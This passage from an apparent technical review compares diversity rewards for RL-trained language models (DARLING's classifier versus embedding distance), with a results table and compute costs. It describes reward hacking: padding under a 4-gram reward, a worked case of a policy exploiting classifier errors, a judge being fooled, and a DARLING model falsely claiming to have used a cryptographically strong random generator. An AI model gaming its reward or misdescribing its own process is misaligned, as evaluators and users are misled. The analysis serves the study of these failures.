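For the 14-billion-parameter model, these averages come from the paper's results on each benchmark. By these averages, pass@1 rose by 3.9 points, but the paper's text gives a gain of 1.9. With either figure, DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@128, and it improved pass@128 more. However, Lee and colleagues showed with other rewards that a higher pass@k doesn't establish that a policy uses more methods.

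The 4-gram reward produced the same kind of padding that Chen and colleagues found with DQO. The policy often switched languages or added reflections on the problem. In one example, it gave a final answer of 8 and then wrote about which steps had been tough, what it had learned and how it would rate the difficulty.

Li and colleagues report no similar padding under the classifier. But they don't describe searching for it systematically, and higher accuracy doesn't rule it out.

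### The nearest comparison with embedding distance

Li and colleagues' ablations compare the classifier with 4-grams but not with embedding distance. Albalak and colleagues come closest to that comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with rewards for embedding distance and two with DARLING, one of which was also rewarded for distance from the original model's answers.

The last column of the table counts the distinct answers among those that beat the original model's average quality for the prompt and were at least 0.2 in cosine distance from the closest of the original model's answers.

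| Diversity reward | Distinct answers out of 64 | Quality | Distinct answers passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
| Average distance | 37.1 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| Classifier | 20.5 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| Average distance + distance from original | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Classifier + distance from original | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |

The distance reward on its own produced far more distinct answers than DARLING's classifier reward, even though the NoveltyBench classifier counted them, which should have favoured DARLING. The classifier reward gave the highest quality but little more variety than the original model. Albalak and colleagues didn't train a version on quality alone, so the table doesn't show how much loss of variety DARLING prevented.

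The rewards also differ in how they use quality. For the average-distance reward, Albalak and colleagues passed the reward model's score through a logistic function centred on −5. A score of 0 becomes 0.993 and a score of 10 becomes almost exactly 1, so once a response is acceptable, nearly all further reward comes from distance. DARLING uses the raw score, so raising it from 5 to 10 doubles the reward. This difference could by itself explain much of the result.

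The training schedules also differed, with ten passes through the data for DARLING and two for the distance reward. Albalak and colleagues say they based all their models on GRPO with division by the standard deviation. If they kept that division for DARLING, they may have weakened the method considerably, because in Li and colleagues' tests the division lowered the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35.

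*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with a retrained DARLING baseline, but MoDA also has roles and a quality threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier. No published study appears to replace the classifier with embedding distance while keeping everything else fixed.

The two signals may complement each other (last row of the table). Adding distance from the original model's answers to the classifier reward raised the number of distinct answers that passed both tests from 1.8 to 16.4. Part of that rise is expected, because one of the tests measures the same kind of distance, though with a different embedder. But the combination produced more than twice as many such answers as the version using distance alone.

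### Advantages of a graded distance

Comparing embeddings takes less compute than using a classifier, because an embedder runs once per response instead of once per pair. A group of eight responses needs 8 embedder runs, compared with as many as 28 classifier runs. For the 64 solutions that EVOL-RL samples per problem, the counts are 64 and as many as 2,016.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by checking each new answer against one random member of each class found so far. If 64 answers contain only five ideas, this takes at most about 320 classifier runs. But it saves little when most answers are different from each other, and a single wrong match can put an answer in the wrong class. Comparing every output with a history of hundreds of thousands, as *DiveR-CT* does, would be impractical if the history contained many classes. Li and colleagues chose a small classifier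 because a full language-model judge would be too slow to use during training.

General-purpose embedders also don't need new labels for each kind of task. Li and colleagues had to build a second classifier for mathematics, and most of NoveltyBench's prompts were chosen under a rule that both prompts and responses be in English. A designer who wants varied computer code or answers in Finnish could use a suitable embedder immediately. The distances might still be misleading, and checking them would require some labels.

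Graded distance is most useful when all acceptable responses mean the same thing, as with the rewritten solutions that Wang and colleagues wanted to vary. A classifier that recognised them all as equivalent would give every rewrite a diversity of zero, but cosine distance can still rank them because it varies with wording.

The same sensitivity to wording is a drawback when a designer wants new ideas, because a distance-based reward gives credit for reworded copies, while a perfect same-meaning classifier would give them none.

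### Can a policy fool the classifier?

A policy can also exploit a classifier's mistakes. Small changes usually earn nothing under a classifier, but one that crosses the decision boundary earns as much as a new idea. Suppose all eight responses in a group have a quality of 1 and say the same thing, but the classifier wrongly judges one of them different from the rest. That response gets a diversity of 1, and the others get 1/7 each. Without division by the standard deviation, its advantage is 0.75. If the reward used average distance instead, and the response were a rewording 0.17 away from seven identical ones, its advantage would be only 0.13.

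Li and colleagues' examples suggest one way this might happen. When prompted for a random animal, the original 70-billion-parameter model gave a quokka four times. The DARLING model gave more varied answers: an axolotl, a narwhal and two quokkas. But one quokka answer included a remark about the animal's smile, and the other included a long account of its habitat. When prompted for a number from 1 to 100, the original model gave 53 four times. DARLING gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, with explanations that included false claims that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator.

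In another example, the user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. The original model answers "Amazon" every time. The model trained with DARLING names three different shops in four answers, repeating Bellroy with a different justification, and explains its choice every time. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct, but they give this user the same suggestion, with explanations the user said they didn't need. These examples don't show whether the classifier labeled the repeated choices as different during training, and the reward model may have independently encouraged the explanations.

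Albalak and colleagues found a similar change in style in the DARLING version with the added distance reward. Its answers averaged 410 tokens, against 261 for the original model, and the share containing lists doubled from 43% to 86%. Asked to "Name one UFC fighter", it named Khabib Nurmagomedov and added a bulleted analysis of his career. The model trained on distance alone changed in the opposite direction. Its answers averaged 23 tokens, and it named the same fighter but added only his nickname. The DARLING version's quality score and added distance reward could each have contributed to its change in style, so the change is weak evidence that the policy was exploiting the classifier.

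The clearest evidence that a policy can exploit a judge's errors comes from Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Their policy learned to write solutions that the training judge counted as different more often than GPT-5.2 did. That judge was a prompted language model, but a policy has the same incentive to exploit the errors of a trained classifier.

Li and colleagues say they rely mainly on NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers because its quality score is vulnerable to reward hacking. The count may also become vulnerable when a classifier trained on the same labels supplies the reward. The classifier's 78% accuracy doesn't address this risk, because the test pairs came from models that had never trained against the classifier. A better test would be to have people label pairs of answers from the DARLING model and check whether the classifier is less accurate on them.
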